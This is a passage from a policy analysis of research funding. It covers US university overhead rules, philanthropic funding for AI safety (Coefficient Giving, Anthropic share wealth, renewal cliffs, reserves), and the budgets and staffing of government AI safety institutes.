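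In September, Congress delayed the rule with a temporary spending law that bars the budget office from completing it through December 11 (AIBS, *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*). On November 5, more than 100 organizations complained to Congress that other agencies were adopting parts of the rule themselves (Knott, 2026, *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*). The Education Department's version would favor applicants with lower overhead rates. NSF has removed from its own draft the provisions that rested only on the budget office's proposal.

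The Senate's spending bills for fiscal 2027, released in November, would keep the negotiated overhead rates of fiscal 2024. The Stand Up for Science Foundation notes that this would make lower rates hard to impose but would not block the rule. House bills covering NSF, NASA and the Departments of Commerce and Energy contain similar protection. As of early December, Congress had not settled the final terms.

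### Do universities profit from overhead?

Universities reply that overhead pays for real costs, many of which they already subsidize. AAU, an association of leading research universities, includes infrastructure and operating expenses in these costs. The 1991 cap supports the point about subsidies, since universities must pay any administrative costs above 26 percent.

British universities recovered 67 percent of the full cost of their research in 2023/24, down from 72 percent in 2016/17, according to *Recovery of full economic costs* (2026). The subsidy they provided from other income grew from £3.9 billion to £6.2 billion. These figures include doctoral research and reflect a different funding system, so they don't measure what American universities lose on federal grants.

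A university can lose money on research as a whole and still gain from expanding. Once it has paid for a building with empty laboratories, another grant may bring in more overhead than it adds in costs, but the same grant may lose money if the university has to build new space for it. Limits on overhead are therefore safest when they apply to future buildings and posts, because universities can still decide against them.

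### Flat rates at private foundations

NIH defended its cap partly by pointing out that many private foundations pay 15 percent or less for overhead. The Gates Foundation, for example, pays universities no more than 10 percent. Universities answer that the comparison is misleading because foundations may pay for some items as direct costs that a federal grant would treat as overhead.

Foundations also provide a much smaller share of research money than the federal government, so universities can more easily absorb their low overhead rates. Nonprofit organizations paid for 8.4 percent of American basic research in 2022, while the federal government paid for 39.6 percent.

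Suppose a university's overhead costs equal 55 percent of its $100 million in eligible direct costs. If the government funds $90 million of the direct costs and pays 55 percent overhead, while a foundation funds $10 million and pays 15 percent, the university is $4 million short. If the foundation funds $90 million and the government $10 million at the same rates, the shortfall is $36 million. A foundation that becomes a field's main funder therefore needs to pay closer to the full cost, either by raising its overhead rate or by including laboratory space and support staff in the direct costs of each grant.

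## Choosing remedies for philanthropic AI safety budgets

AI safety research already depends on one main funder. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, makes grants mostly on behalf of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August alone, it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These commitments grew by 109 percent in 2025 and should grow by at least 185 percent in 2026, compared with about 15 percent a year for the NIH budget during its doubling.

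Coefficient Giving did not foresee this pace. In March, its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend time helping to create new organizations that would grow later. By September, that giving was on course to nearly triple. If Coefficient could not predict its own budget six months ahead, its grantees probably could not either.

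### Where the money comes from

Other funders are growing too, including Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors; the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI; Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit; and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Most of the figures below are rough estimates from public statements, and some money may be counted twice because funders give to each other's programs.

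| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | more than 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 20–40 |

The five funders together expect to provide about $1.7 billion in 2026, nearly 60 percent of it from Coefficient. The OpenAI Foundation's figure covers what it calls AI resilience, which includes biosecurity and cybersecurity.

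The money behind these names comes from a few fortunes. Most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given to all causes came from Tuna and Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Coefficient is recruiting other donors, who supplied more than $200 million of the $1 billion it directed in 2025. But many of the likely new donors hold shares in the same two AI companies.

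### Wealth held in AI shares

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, listed on the stock market in November 2026. It priced 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). According to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, the shares closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading and had fallen 10 percent, to $87.64, by the close two trading days later. The Nasdaq as a whole rose about 6 percent on that later day.

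Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company's prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. They may have to wait until November 2027 to sell most of their shares. Employees have pledged about $23 billion, which the company will match with its own shares. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that staff could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day. Many cannot sell or give away the rest until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Even then, employees may put their gifts in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no legal deadline for distributing the money.

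OpenAI's listing has slipped. In June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company might wait, though in early September Smith still described both companies' listings as expected in 2026. In November, OpenAI's president said the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). A grantee that had hired expecting OpenAI money in early 2027 would now need at least several more months of support from someone else.

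### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

AI safety suddenly lost a large funder in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. The FTX Future Fund, financed by Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at FTX, had given $132 million in grants, including about $32 million for AI safety, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*. Its staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor many grants it had promised.

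After FTX collapsed, its grantees had to replace promised money immediately, and some also faced demands to return money they had already received. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, later agreed to return about $27 million to the FTX bankruptcy estate.

A field can lose its funding without fraud, and nobody has suggested that today's donors are committing any. The Future Fund's promises depended on the value of one volatile business, and a promise backed only by Anthropic shares would too. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity that funds research on wild animal welfare, told Pollard that effective altruists, who also fund much AI safety work, have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. The growth of 2026 has made that hard to avoid in AI safety.

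### Coefficient's case for speed

Coefficient gives two main reasons for growing so fast. The first is that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly, may arrive within a few years, so research to help people prepare for it could come too late. Coefficient is uncertain about the timing and thinks most of its work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took longer.

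The second reason is that much more money may be coming. Organizations need time to plan, hire and expand, so Coefficient argues that money they receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years. A group that has grown from 20 people to 60 by 2028 can use a large gift that year better than one that still has 20.

Coefficient Giving makes a related argument for its global health program in *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026). It argues that charities can do the most good if total spending from all funders is smooth over time, because each year's best opportunities then get funded. Donors with cash now should therefore spend ahead of donors whose money will come later. On this reasoning, Coefficient raised its 2026 commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion.

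The argument applies less well to AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) says that delivering health programs is easier to scale than research or advocacy. A vaccination program can often reach another district by repeating what worked in the last one. A new AI safety laboratory needs senior researchers, who are already scarce, so early money mostly builds capacity that is valuable only if someone funds it later.

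### How far to rely on later donors

Coefficient describes future global health funding as the product of three uncertain values: what the assets will be worth, what share donors will give away soon, and what share of that will go to the cause. The same calculation applies to AI safety. If Anthropic's founders gave away 5 percent of their $112 billion pledge each year, and a fifth of that went to AI safety, the field would get $1.1 billion a year. Halving all three values would reduce this to $140 million, while raising each by 50 percent would increase it to $3.8 billion.

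Coefficient argues that later funding is as likely to be much larger than it expects as it is to be low or zero. These possibilities don't cancel out, because an extra dollar does more good in a poor year than in a rich one. Suppose a funder has $2 billion to spend over two years, and other donors will bring either $3 billion or nothing in the second year, with equal odds. Suppose also that each doubling of a year's total spending adds the same benefit, so that the benefit follows a logarithm. If the funder spends x billion dollars in the first year, the expected benefit is

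V = ln(x) + ½ ln(5 − x) + ½ ln(2 − x)

The best amount to spend in the first year is $1.25 billion. A funder that treated the average outcome, $1.5 billion, as certain would spend $1.75 billion in the first year and have only $250 million left if the other donors gave nothing. If the other donors' $3 billion were certain, the funder should spend everything in the first year.

Urgency changes the answer only modestly. If there were also a 15 percent chance that second-year spending would come too late to matter, the best first-year amount would rise from $1.25 billion to $1.33 billion. Spending ahead of later donors is therefore sensible, but a funder that is unsure they will appear should keep a substantial sum for later years.

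### Too few grantmakers and founders

Coefficient says staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more. By one rough estimate from March 2026, only 30 to 60 people in the world work full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. If they handled all the $1.7 billion expected in 2026, each would handle about $30 million to $60 million.

Adding grantmakers would not end the shortage of projects. In July 2026, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* reported that Coefficient and other funders received no promising applications for most of the activities they want to support. Grantmakers therefore have to find a founder and help design an organization, which takes far more time per dollar than renewing a successful grant.

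Critics reply that several established groups could each use another $10 million with little further investigation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also hires temporary grantmakers, who study applications for a month or two. Both points suggest that the shortage partly reflects funders' standards. A funder could spend faster if it reviewed applications less thoroughly or accepted less exceptional projects, but it would need a way to check whether the extra grants were worthwhile.

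### A model of how much the field can absorb

PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, tried to estimate the mismatch between the money available for AI safety and the field's capacity to use it well. In the main scenario, available funding jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays level until 2035. At first the field can use only $0.92 billion of this well, about 13 percent. Its capacity catches up in 2033, and by then about $20 billion will have had to wait or go elsewhere.

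The jump comes from Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation, and the model assumes both can sell their shares in 2028. That date is plausible for the founders, who will be free to sell by late 2027. But the OpenAI Foundation is already making grants, and Anthropic's employees can start giving in earnest in 2027, so money will probably arrive more gradually than in the model. Both sources also depend on the price of AI shares, so they could shrink together.

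The model's starting point is too low. Its figure for the whole field's funding in 2025 is $0.22 billion, but Coefficient alone committed $0.35 billion that year, though differences in what counts as AI safety explain part of the gap. If grants worth $1.7 billion in 2026 last two and a half years on average, they pay for about $0.7 billion of work a year. Another $1.7 billion of such grants in 2027 would raise the total to about $1.4 billion a year, well above the model's estimate of what the field can use in 2028. Either the field can grow faster than the model assumes, or its funders are already exceeding what it can spend well, and budgets alone are not enough to tell which.

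The assumption about later growth is more optimistic. The field's capacity would have to grow by about 49 percent a year to get from $0.92 billion in 2028 to the model's $14.86 billion in 2035. A field could perhaps grow that fast from a small base, but it would have to recruit experienced people from AI companies and universities rather than wait for new doctoral graduates.

PierreChuzeville presents the model as a scenario, not a forecast, and invites criticism. Its exact figures deserve little weight, but its main warning would hold despite large errors. Even if the field could use three times as much money in 2028 as the model assumes, $4 billion of that year's money would still be left over.

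### What delay costs

Holding money back for a few years allows the field to grow, but the money loses value if it arrives too late. The useful window is the period in which safety research can still affect how transformative AI turns out. Suppose there is a 15 percent chance each year that this window closes, and invested money earns 4.5 percent a year after inflation. A fund makes equal payments, adjusted for inflation, at the start of each year. The value it can expect to deliver in time, as a share of its starting capital, is

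V = s × [1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …]

Here s is the yearly payment as a share of the starting capital, h is the yearly chance that the window closes, and the sum has one term for each payment. A perpetual endowment can pay 4.3 percent a year without shrinking, so with h at 15 percent it delivers 0.043/0.15, or about 0.29 of its starting value. A ten-year spend-down pays 12.1 percent a year and delivers about 0.65. The table varies h and adds a five-year spend-down.

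| Yearly chance that the window closes | Perpetual endowment | Ten-year spend-down | Five-year spend-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.15 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 5% | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 15% | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 25% | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.67 |

Spending everything immediately would always deliver 1.00. Waiting is better if the yearly chance is below 4.3 percent, because investment returns outweigh the risk of being late. Above 4.3 percent, spending faster is better unless haste wastes money. At 15 percent, a five-year plan beats a ten-year plan as long as spending twice as fast reduces each dollar's usefulness by less than about 20 percent.

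If a year's delay carries a 15 percent chance of being too late, putting off a dollar of spending for that year costs about 11 cents, even after counting the return earned by waiting. In the earlier example of a program growing by $100 million, the cheapest ramp-up then takes three years. It takes four years if the chance is 10 percent and two if it is 25 percent. Coefficient went from $168 million to more than $1 billion in two years, which is defensible for someone who thinks the window is closing quickly, though the waste in that example was only illustrative.

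The calculation assigns no value to work done after the window closes, which is probably too low. Societies will still need research on AI systems after transformative AI arrives, and some permanent funding would be useful then. The chance of closure may also rise as AI improves, which would favor spending somewhat later than a constant 15 percent chance suggests. Neither correction would make a perpetual endowment the best use of most of the money if transformative AI is likely within ten years.

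### When the 2026 grants run out

Two- and three-year grants made in 2026 will mostly come up for renewal in 2028 and 2029. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be untrustworthy. That money would run out around autumn 2028. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. That grant would last until about autumn 2029.

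The size of the renewal cliff depends on what Coefficient commits after 2026. Suppose half of each year's commitments go to two-year grants and half to three-year grants, and every grantee asks to renew at the same size and length. The table compares what happens if commitments fall back to their 2025 level of $351 million from 2027 on with what happens if they stay at $1 billion. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

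| Year | Renewals due, $351 million a year | Renewals without money | Renewals due, $1 billion a year | Left for new grantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 260 | 0 | 260 | 740 |
| 2028 | 676 | 325 | 676 | 324 |
| 2029 | 676 | 325 | 1,000 | 0 |

If commitments fall back, nearly half of the renewals in 2028 and 2029 go unfunded, even if Coefficient supports no new grantees. The shortfall would not be visible in 2027, the year after the surge, because there is enough money for every renewal that year. If commitments stay at $1 billion, every existing group can continue, but by 2029 no money is left for new ones. To keep funding newcomers, Coefficient would have to increase its commitments again, close some existing groups or persuade other donors to fund them.

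Coefficient may have to decide whether to renew grants before it knows how much Anthropic's founders will give. A grantee whose two-year grant began in August 2026 needs a decision by August 2027 to have a year's notice, but the founders may be unable to sell most of their shares until that November.

### Checkpoints during a fast ramp

The ramp equation used earlier to plan NIH's budget also works for a foundation, but Coefficient has already made the increase that the equation would have spread over time. Checkpoints can still keep the next increase from making a later drop in funding larger. Coefficient committed a third of its expected 2026 total in one month, so a yearly review is too slow, and it should check the warning signs every quarter.

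Rising cost per project is normally a warning sign, but in AI safety it can be intended, because Coefficient is encouraging larger computing budgets and higher salaries, which help nonprofits compete with AI companies for staff. Coefficient should record what each grant is meant to buy and compare that with what the grantee adds. Its yearly support for Epoch has risen to at least 2.7 times the earlier average, and Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity. This suggests that the extra money is paying mainly for growth.

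Faster approval makes it harder to monitor the quality of grants. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute just 12 days after first talking to its founder. The institute will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Quick decisions save time for grantmakers and applicants, and the best projects may need little study. To check quality, Coefficient could ask a grantmaker who had no part in the original decision to re-examine one grant in ten. Its technical team made more than 200 grants in 2025, so this would have meant about 20 extra reviews.

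If the reviews find a problem, funders can afford to pause. Assuming a 15 percent chance that the window closes, holding back $200 million for a year costs about $22 million. The pause is worthwhile if it makes the money at least 13 percent more useful. At a checkpoint, funders should hold back further growth but continue renewals, because a delay would do the most harm to groups that have already hired.

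### Longer grants and early renewal decisions

Deciding on renewals early is the cheapest way to protect grantees, because it changes when the funder decides and not how much it spends. Suppose a group has a two-year grant of $10 million a year. If Coefficient waits until one month before the grant ends to say it won't renew, the group has to dismiss almost everyone at once. If it says so after the first year, the group still has $10 million, enough to work at full size for six months and at half size for another 12, which gives staff time to finish projects and find other jobs.

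An early decision relies on less evidence, since a new organization may have achieved little in its first year. If the funder is unsure, it could promise one more year of funding and decide on the rest later. This would resemble HHMI's phase-out support for investigators it does not renew.

Varying the length of grants would reduce the amount that comes up for renewal at once. If Coefficient had divided its $1 billion equally among two-, three- and four-year grants, about $333 million would come up for renewal in each of 2028, 2029 and 2030, instead of $500 million in each of 2028 and 2029. It can still get close to this by extending some existing grants. Longer grants also save staff time, which matters more here than at an agency with many reviewers.

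The drawback of long grants is that the field's priorities can change a great deal in four years. A funder can make the second half of a long grant depend on milestones it states at the start. It should give long grants to groups that provide data, training or evaluation, which many research programs will need, and shorter ones to groups pursuing a single technical idea.

### Reserves outside AI shares

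A reserve suits AI safety better than any other remedy, because the main danger is that several donors lose money at the same time. Suppose a foundation holds $1 billion of AI shares and has promised grantees $600 million over the next two years. If the shares fall by 60 percent, the foundation has $400 million left and is $200 million short of what it promised. If it had moved $600 million into short-term government bonds before the fall, it could pay every grant and still have $160 million of shares.

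The foundation gives up some gains for this safety. If the shares doubled instead, it would have $1.4 billion, not $2 billion. Some donors may want to hold AI shares as a hedge, since the shares could rise most if AI advances quickly, which is when safety research needs money soonest. That is a reasonable argument for money they have not yet promised, but a poor one for promised money, because a single company's shares can fall even while AI advances, for example if a competitor overtakes it.

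The Whitaker Foundation moved its capital from shares into bonds before it closed. AI donors could follow the same rule from the beginning by selling enough shares to cover each grant when they promise it. Anthropic's founders and staff cannot sell most of their shares until their restrictions end. Until then, they should describe their plans as intentions, and grantees should not hire staff in expectation of the money.

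Coefficient, or another funder with cash, could also pay for a reserve for the whole field. In the example with equal shares of two- and three-year grants, the 2026 grants support about $417 million of work a year. Six months of that work would cost about $208 million, or about a fifth of Coefficient's 2026 commitments. Half that sum would be enough if no more than half of the groups lost their funding. To guard against another FTX, an independent body should hold the reserve in cash and bonds, with money from more than one donor. The earlier comparison of reserves favored leaving the money with the foundation, which can use it for new grants, but it assumed the foundation would survive.

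### Notice before a funder leaves

MacArthur supplied about a third of the private money in nuclear security before it left the field, and it spread its final grants over three years. Coefficient supplies nearly 60 percent of the money from the five large AI safety funders. If it left, the other four would have to more than double their 2026 giving to replace its money. Even a partial withdrawal would therefore require longer notice than MacArthur gave.

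Coefficient has been clearer about whether its funding will last in global health than in AI safety. It told GiveWell's supporters that the $1 billion was a one-off surge and that later funding might never appear. It told AI safety grantees that it aims to keep growing as long as it finds projects worth backing, which they could reasonably take as a reason to hire permanent staff. Coefficient would do better to announce a base that it expects to maintain and a surge that it may not repeat, and to tell each grantee which part pays for its work.

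Coefficient could also guarantee at least $500 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Even in the worst case, this would pay for about 74 percent of the renewals due in 2028 and 67 percent of those due in 2029, compared with 52 percent in both years at the 2025 level. Laboratories could then plan for a cut of a quarter to a third instead of a half. To make the guarantee credible, Coefficient would have to set aside $1.5 billion, because a guarantee backed by falling shares would fail just when grantees needed it.

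Coefficient wants global health to become less dependent on any single funder, including Coefficient. The same aim makes sense in AI safety, but a funder that grows faster than everyone else makes the field more dependent on it in the short run. Coefficient could offset this by introducing its larger grantees to new donors in 2027, before their grants come up for renewal, much as Whitaker's officers did for biomedical engineering.

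### A small endowment at most

An endowment is a poor choice for most AI safety money if the window for useful spending may close soon. But a small endowment costs little and would keep part of the field funded if AI advances slowly and donors lose interest. Even if the window has a 15 percent chance of closing each year, there is a 20 percent chance that it will still be open after ten years.

Suppose a donor gives $10 billion. Spending all of it over ten years delivers 0.65 of its value in time. Putting $1 billion into a perpetual endowment and spending the other $9 billion over ten years delivers 0.61, about 6 percent less. In return, the field gets about $43 million a year indefinitely. That is small compared with Coefficient's current budget, but close to the $46 million its technical AI safety team gave in all of 2024. It could pay for senior researchers who train others and data that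 would be expensive to collect again.

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund may come to resemble an endowment. Anthropic gave it 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion soon after the listing, but has announced no timetable for spending them and has not yet published full details of how the fund will operate. A payout of 4.5 percent would be about $3.3 billion a year across all the causes it supports. But while the fund holds only Anthropic shares, even a payout rule that smooths spending could not protect grantees from a lasting fall in the share price. A safety program that wants steady income from the fund should ask for a term endowment, paid in cash and invested in bonds, instead of a yearly share of the fund's value.

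### Overhead, pay and computing

Strict caps on overhead would do little good in AI safety. The caps discussed earlier were meant to stop universities from borrowing to build laboratories, but independent AI safety groups spend most of their money on people and computing. As the field's main funder, Coefficient should pay close to the full cost of the work, including at universities.

The fixed costs to watch are leases, computing contracts and salaries. If a group with a two-year grant signs a five-year office lease at $1.5 million a year, it will still owe $4.5 million when the grant ends. A grant agreement could require the group to sign only leases and computing contracts that end no later than its funding, or to hold cash to cover the remainder. Short contracts usually cost more per year, but they make it easier for the group to shrink if its funding falls.

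Pay raises are harder to reverse. A group with $30 million a year can employ 100 researchers at $300,000 each, or 75 at $400,000. If it raises everyone's pay to the higher rate during the boom and its budget then falls by a third, it can keep only 50 people, compared with about 67 at the old rate. Some increase is probably unavoidable, because AI companies can offer safety researchers millions of dollars a year. A group can limit the lasting cost by paying part of the increase as a bonus for staying until the end of the grant. Staff would know which part of their income depends on the boom, and the group could end the bonus without cutting anyone's basic pay.

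## Choosing remedies for government AI safety budgets

Governments spend far less on AI safety than Coefficient does. Britain's AI Security Institute has about $80 million a year, and its American counterpart has about $10 million. A public institute also has fewer ways to protect itself from a bust, because it usually can't choose its growth rate, set money aside for bad years, or promise funds that its legislature has not approved.

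### What governments have committed

The AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models and studies how to reduce their risks. It is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), not a separate legal body, so ministers could probably merge or close it without passing a law. DSIT (2025) plans to give it £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30, down from £66 million in 2025–26. DSIT says this is enough to maintain current operations. But if prices rise by 2.5 percent a year, the 2029–30 budget will buy about 18 percent less than the 2025–26 budget did.

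In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The effect depends on how many years the money has to last. Spread over the three years to March 2030, it would raise the yearly budget from £60 million to £100 million. If the next settlement returned to £60 million, the institute would lose 40 percent of its budget at once. It could limit the damage by spending much of the addition on computing and grants that end by March 2030.

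The institute already makes some outside grants. Its £5 million Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The institute also leads the Alignment Project, which uses money from an international coalition to fund research on making AI systems safe and reliable. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* puts the project at C$29 million. Canada's share is only about 3 percent, so the project could continue without Canada much more easily than without Britain.

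The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For 2026, Federal Budget IQ reports, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research but only "up to" $10 million on the center, so the center has no guaranteed minimum.

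The administration wants to raise the center's budget from $11 million, by NIST's count, to $28 million in 2027. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory funding from $844 million to $729 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The rest of the laboratory program would therefore lose about $132 million, which could make the center's growth unpopular within NIST.

Canada's AI safety institute started in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* reports that a new national strategy provides another C$50 million to expand it. The institute is housed in the federal innovation department, and Ottawa pays outside researchers through CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, according to The Logic.

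| Program | Period of current funding | Who can reduce it | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Planned to March 2030 | Ministers, the Treasury and Parliament | Staff, model testing, some outside grants |
| US center | One year at a time | Congress; NIST, within the $10 million maximum | Staff, model testing, joint research |
| Canada's institute | Five years from 2024, plus the new money | The cabinet and Parliament | Government research, grants through CIFAR |

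Much larger sums are available for general AI research, and safety researchers can compete for them. Britain's main research funder has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, though the UK government notes that part of this may change. In the United States, the administration requested $3.9 billion for NSF in 2026 and Congress provided $8.75 billion. The administration then requested about $4 billion for 2027, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. A laboratory that relies on NSF has to plan for anything from a level budget to a cut of more than half. The European Union sets its research budget for seven years at a time, but DSIT said in 2025 that the size and scope of the next program still depended on negotiations.

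### How public money differs from a foundation's

Coefficient can approve a grant in 12 days, but NIST has to start preparing its budget more than a year before it can spend the money. In June 2026, NIST was spending its 2026 budget, waiting for Congress to settle the 2027 budget and preparing its request for 2028. If the center discovered a new danger that month, it would normally have to wait until October 2027 for money to study it, unless NIST moved funds from other work.

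Congress is often late as well. Negotiators published the 2026 agreement in January, three months into the fiscal year. For 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its bills on November 12, six weeks after the year began. Agencies usually keep operating on temporary funding at the old level, but they have little freedom to start new work.

British ministers can give an institute a funding plan covering several years, but the plan is not binding. DSIT calls its four-year figures "a guide" and still asks Parliament for money every year. Priorities can also change within a year, as they did in December 2025, when DSIT adopted a new set of priority outcomes after a change of Secretary of State (DSIT, 2026).

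Rules on unspent money matter most while an institute is growing. An institute that receives money for 50 new posts and fills only 30 will underspend. A foundation would keep the difference for next year, but a public agency may have to return it, and the finance ministry may conclude that the institute needs less. British rules let DSIT move some money between years when a project is unavoidably delayed, which reduces the pressure to hire in a hurry.

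### Keeping staff

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that government AI safety institutes have "had a hard time keeping and retaining staff". Berger has an interest in the comparison because Coefficient funds private groups that recruit the same people, but recent turnover at the American center supports his claim. In April 2026 its director lost the job within days of being hired. The replacement, Chris Fall, left after three months, according to the cybersecurity reporter Derek Johnson. By November the center still had no permanent leader and had lost other staff, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A larger budget alone would not prevent this kind of leadership turnover.

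The British account is more encouraging. DSIT says the AI Security Institute has grown to more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models. But headcount can grow even when many people leave, so this growth is only weak evidence about retention.

Pay is an obstacle because governments generally set salaries by grade and can't match what AI companies offer. Some governments allow exceptions for scarce specialists. A House bill on the American center would let it hire a limited number of "critical technical experts", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed removing the limit but withdrew the amendment because the right number was not yet clear.

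An institute that can't match private pay can still hire faster. Suppose it has 100 posts, 30 percent of its staff leave each year, and it takes six months to replace each person. About 13 posts will be empty at any time. Halving either the departure rate or the hiring time would reduce this to about 7. Faster hiring is usually the cheaper of the two, although it doesn't bring back the experience of the people who left.

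Institutes can also plan for staff who stay only a short time. DSIT brings in outside specialists through an exchange program, and the AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, its software for testing models, so that anyone can use it. Tools like this remain useful after their builders leave. The field also loses less if a departing employee joins a university or nonprofit and continues the same work.

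### How a 20 percent cut affects staff and grants

Suppose a public program has a budget of $100 million a year. It spends $70 million on 175 permanent posts, at $400,000 each including computing. The other $30 million goes to outside grants that last three years and cost $1 million a year each, so the program starts 10 grants a year and has 30 running at a time. The legislature then permanently cuts the budget to $80 million a year.

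If the program pays its grants in instalments, it owes $20 million on earlier ones, which comes to $90 million together with salaries. Even if it starts no new grants, it is $10 million short and must cut 25 posts or break its promises to researchers. A program that pays up front owes nothing on earlier grants, so it can keep all its staff and spend $10 million on new grants, enough for about three.

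The table compares this approach with one that cuts staff and grants by 20 percent each. It shows the first year after the cut and assumes the program keeps its promises to existing grantees.

| How the program divides the cut | Payment method | Posts lost | New grants (10 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects staff where possible | Instalments | 25 | 0 |
| Protects staff where possible | Up front | 0 | 3 |
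| Cuts both by 20 percent | Instalments | 35 | 4 |
| Cuts both by 20 percent | Up front | 35 | 8 |

Up-front funding doesn't protect outside research in the long run, but it gives laboratories time to adjust. If the program keeps all its staff, the number of running grants it can support falls from 30 to 23 in the first year, 17 in the second and 10 in the third. The program could achieve the same gradual decline while paying grants in instalments with a reserve of $20 million, if the law allowed it to save.

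The number of posts lost may be an underestimate, because dismissing permanent staff costs money. If notice and severance pay equal half a post's annual cost, dismissing someone on the first day of the year saves only $200,000 that year. The instalment program would then have to dismiss 50 people to save $10 million.

If 30 percent of the staff leave during the year and the program replaces nobody, it saves about $10.5 million without any dismissals. But who leaves depends on outside job offers, so the program may lose a whole testing team and keep people it needs less. It should therefore exempt a few essential posts from a hiring freeze, even if that means some dismissals elsewhere.

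### Remedies an agency can adopt, and those that need a law

An agency can often choose up-front funding by itself, as NIH did, though its legislature may later limit the practice. If the program in the example switched, it would make 10 fewer grants, the equivalent of one year of awards. Prepaid money is safer once it has left the government, so Canada could protect its outside grants by paying CIFAR in advance.

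| Remedy | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Up-front funding of outside grants | Often the agency alone, within its spending law |
| Ramp tied to posts filled | The agency for its hiring plan; the legislature or finance ministry for keeping unspent money |
| Multiyear settlement with a real growth floor | The finance ministry in Britain; Congress in the United States |
| End date with an early review | The agency for its own grants; the legislature for a program set up by law |
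| Statutory fund | The legislature |
| Overhead terms | The agency for which items count as direct costs; usually others for the rate |

A growth floor would cost little at the scale of the British institute. With inflation of 2.5 percent, raising its £60 million budget by 2 percent a year in real terms would take it to about £69 million in 2029–30. This would add £17 million to planned spending over four years, a seventh of the increase announced in October. A smaller but dependable increase might have let the institute hire permanent staff a year earlier. A later government could still cancel the promise, but it would have to do so openly.

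Tying growth to posts filled would suit the American center, because nobody seems sure how large it should be. The House bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew that amendment too. At $400,000 per post, $10 million pays for 25 people and $100 million for 250. If the center doubled its staff each year, it would need four years to grow from 25 people to 250. Congress could authorize all the increases at the start and release each one once the center had filled, say, 80 percent of its existing posts.

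The threshold has to allow for ordinary vacancies. The institute in the turnover example never has more than about 87 percent of its posts filled, so a 90 percent threshold would stop it from ever growing. Such a rule could also trap an institute whose real problem is low pay. The legislature could avoid that by letting the institute use some of the unspent salary money to pay scarce specialists more.

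An end date works better for a grant program than for an institute. If a grant program ends in 2032, a review in 2030 gives most three-year grantees time to find other money. Permanent staff at an institute may start leaving as soon as the review begins, and good candidates will be reluctant to join. The House bill's authorization for the center runs out in 2032, but Congress often keeps funding programs after their authorizations expire. Reviewers in 2030 could therefore assume the center will continue unless Congress closes it, and decide what it should do next.

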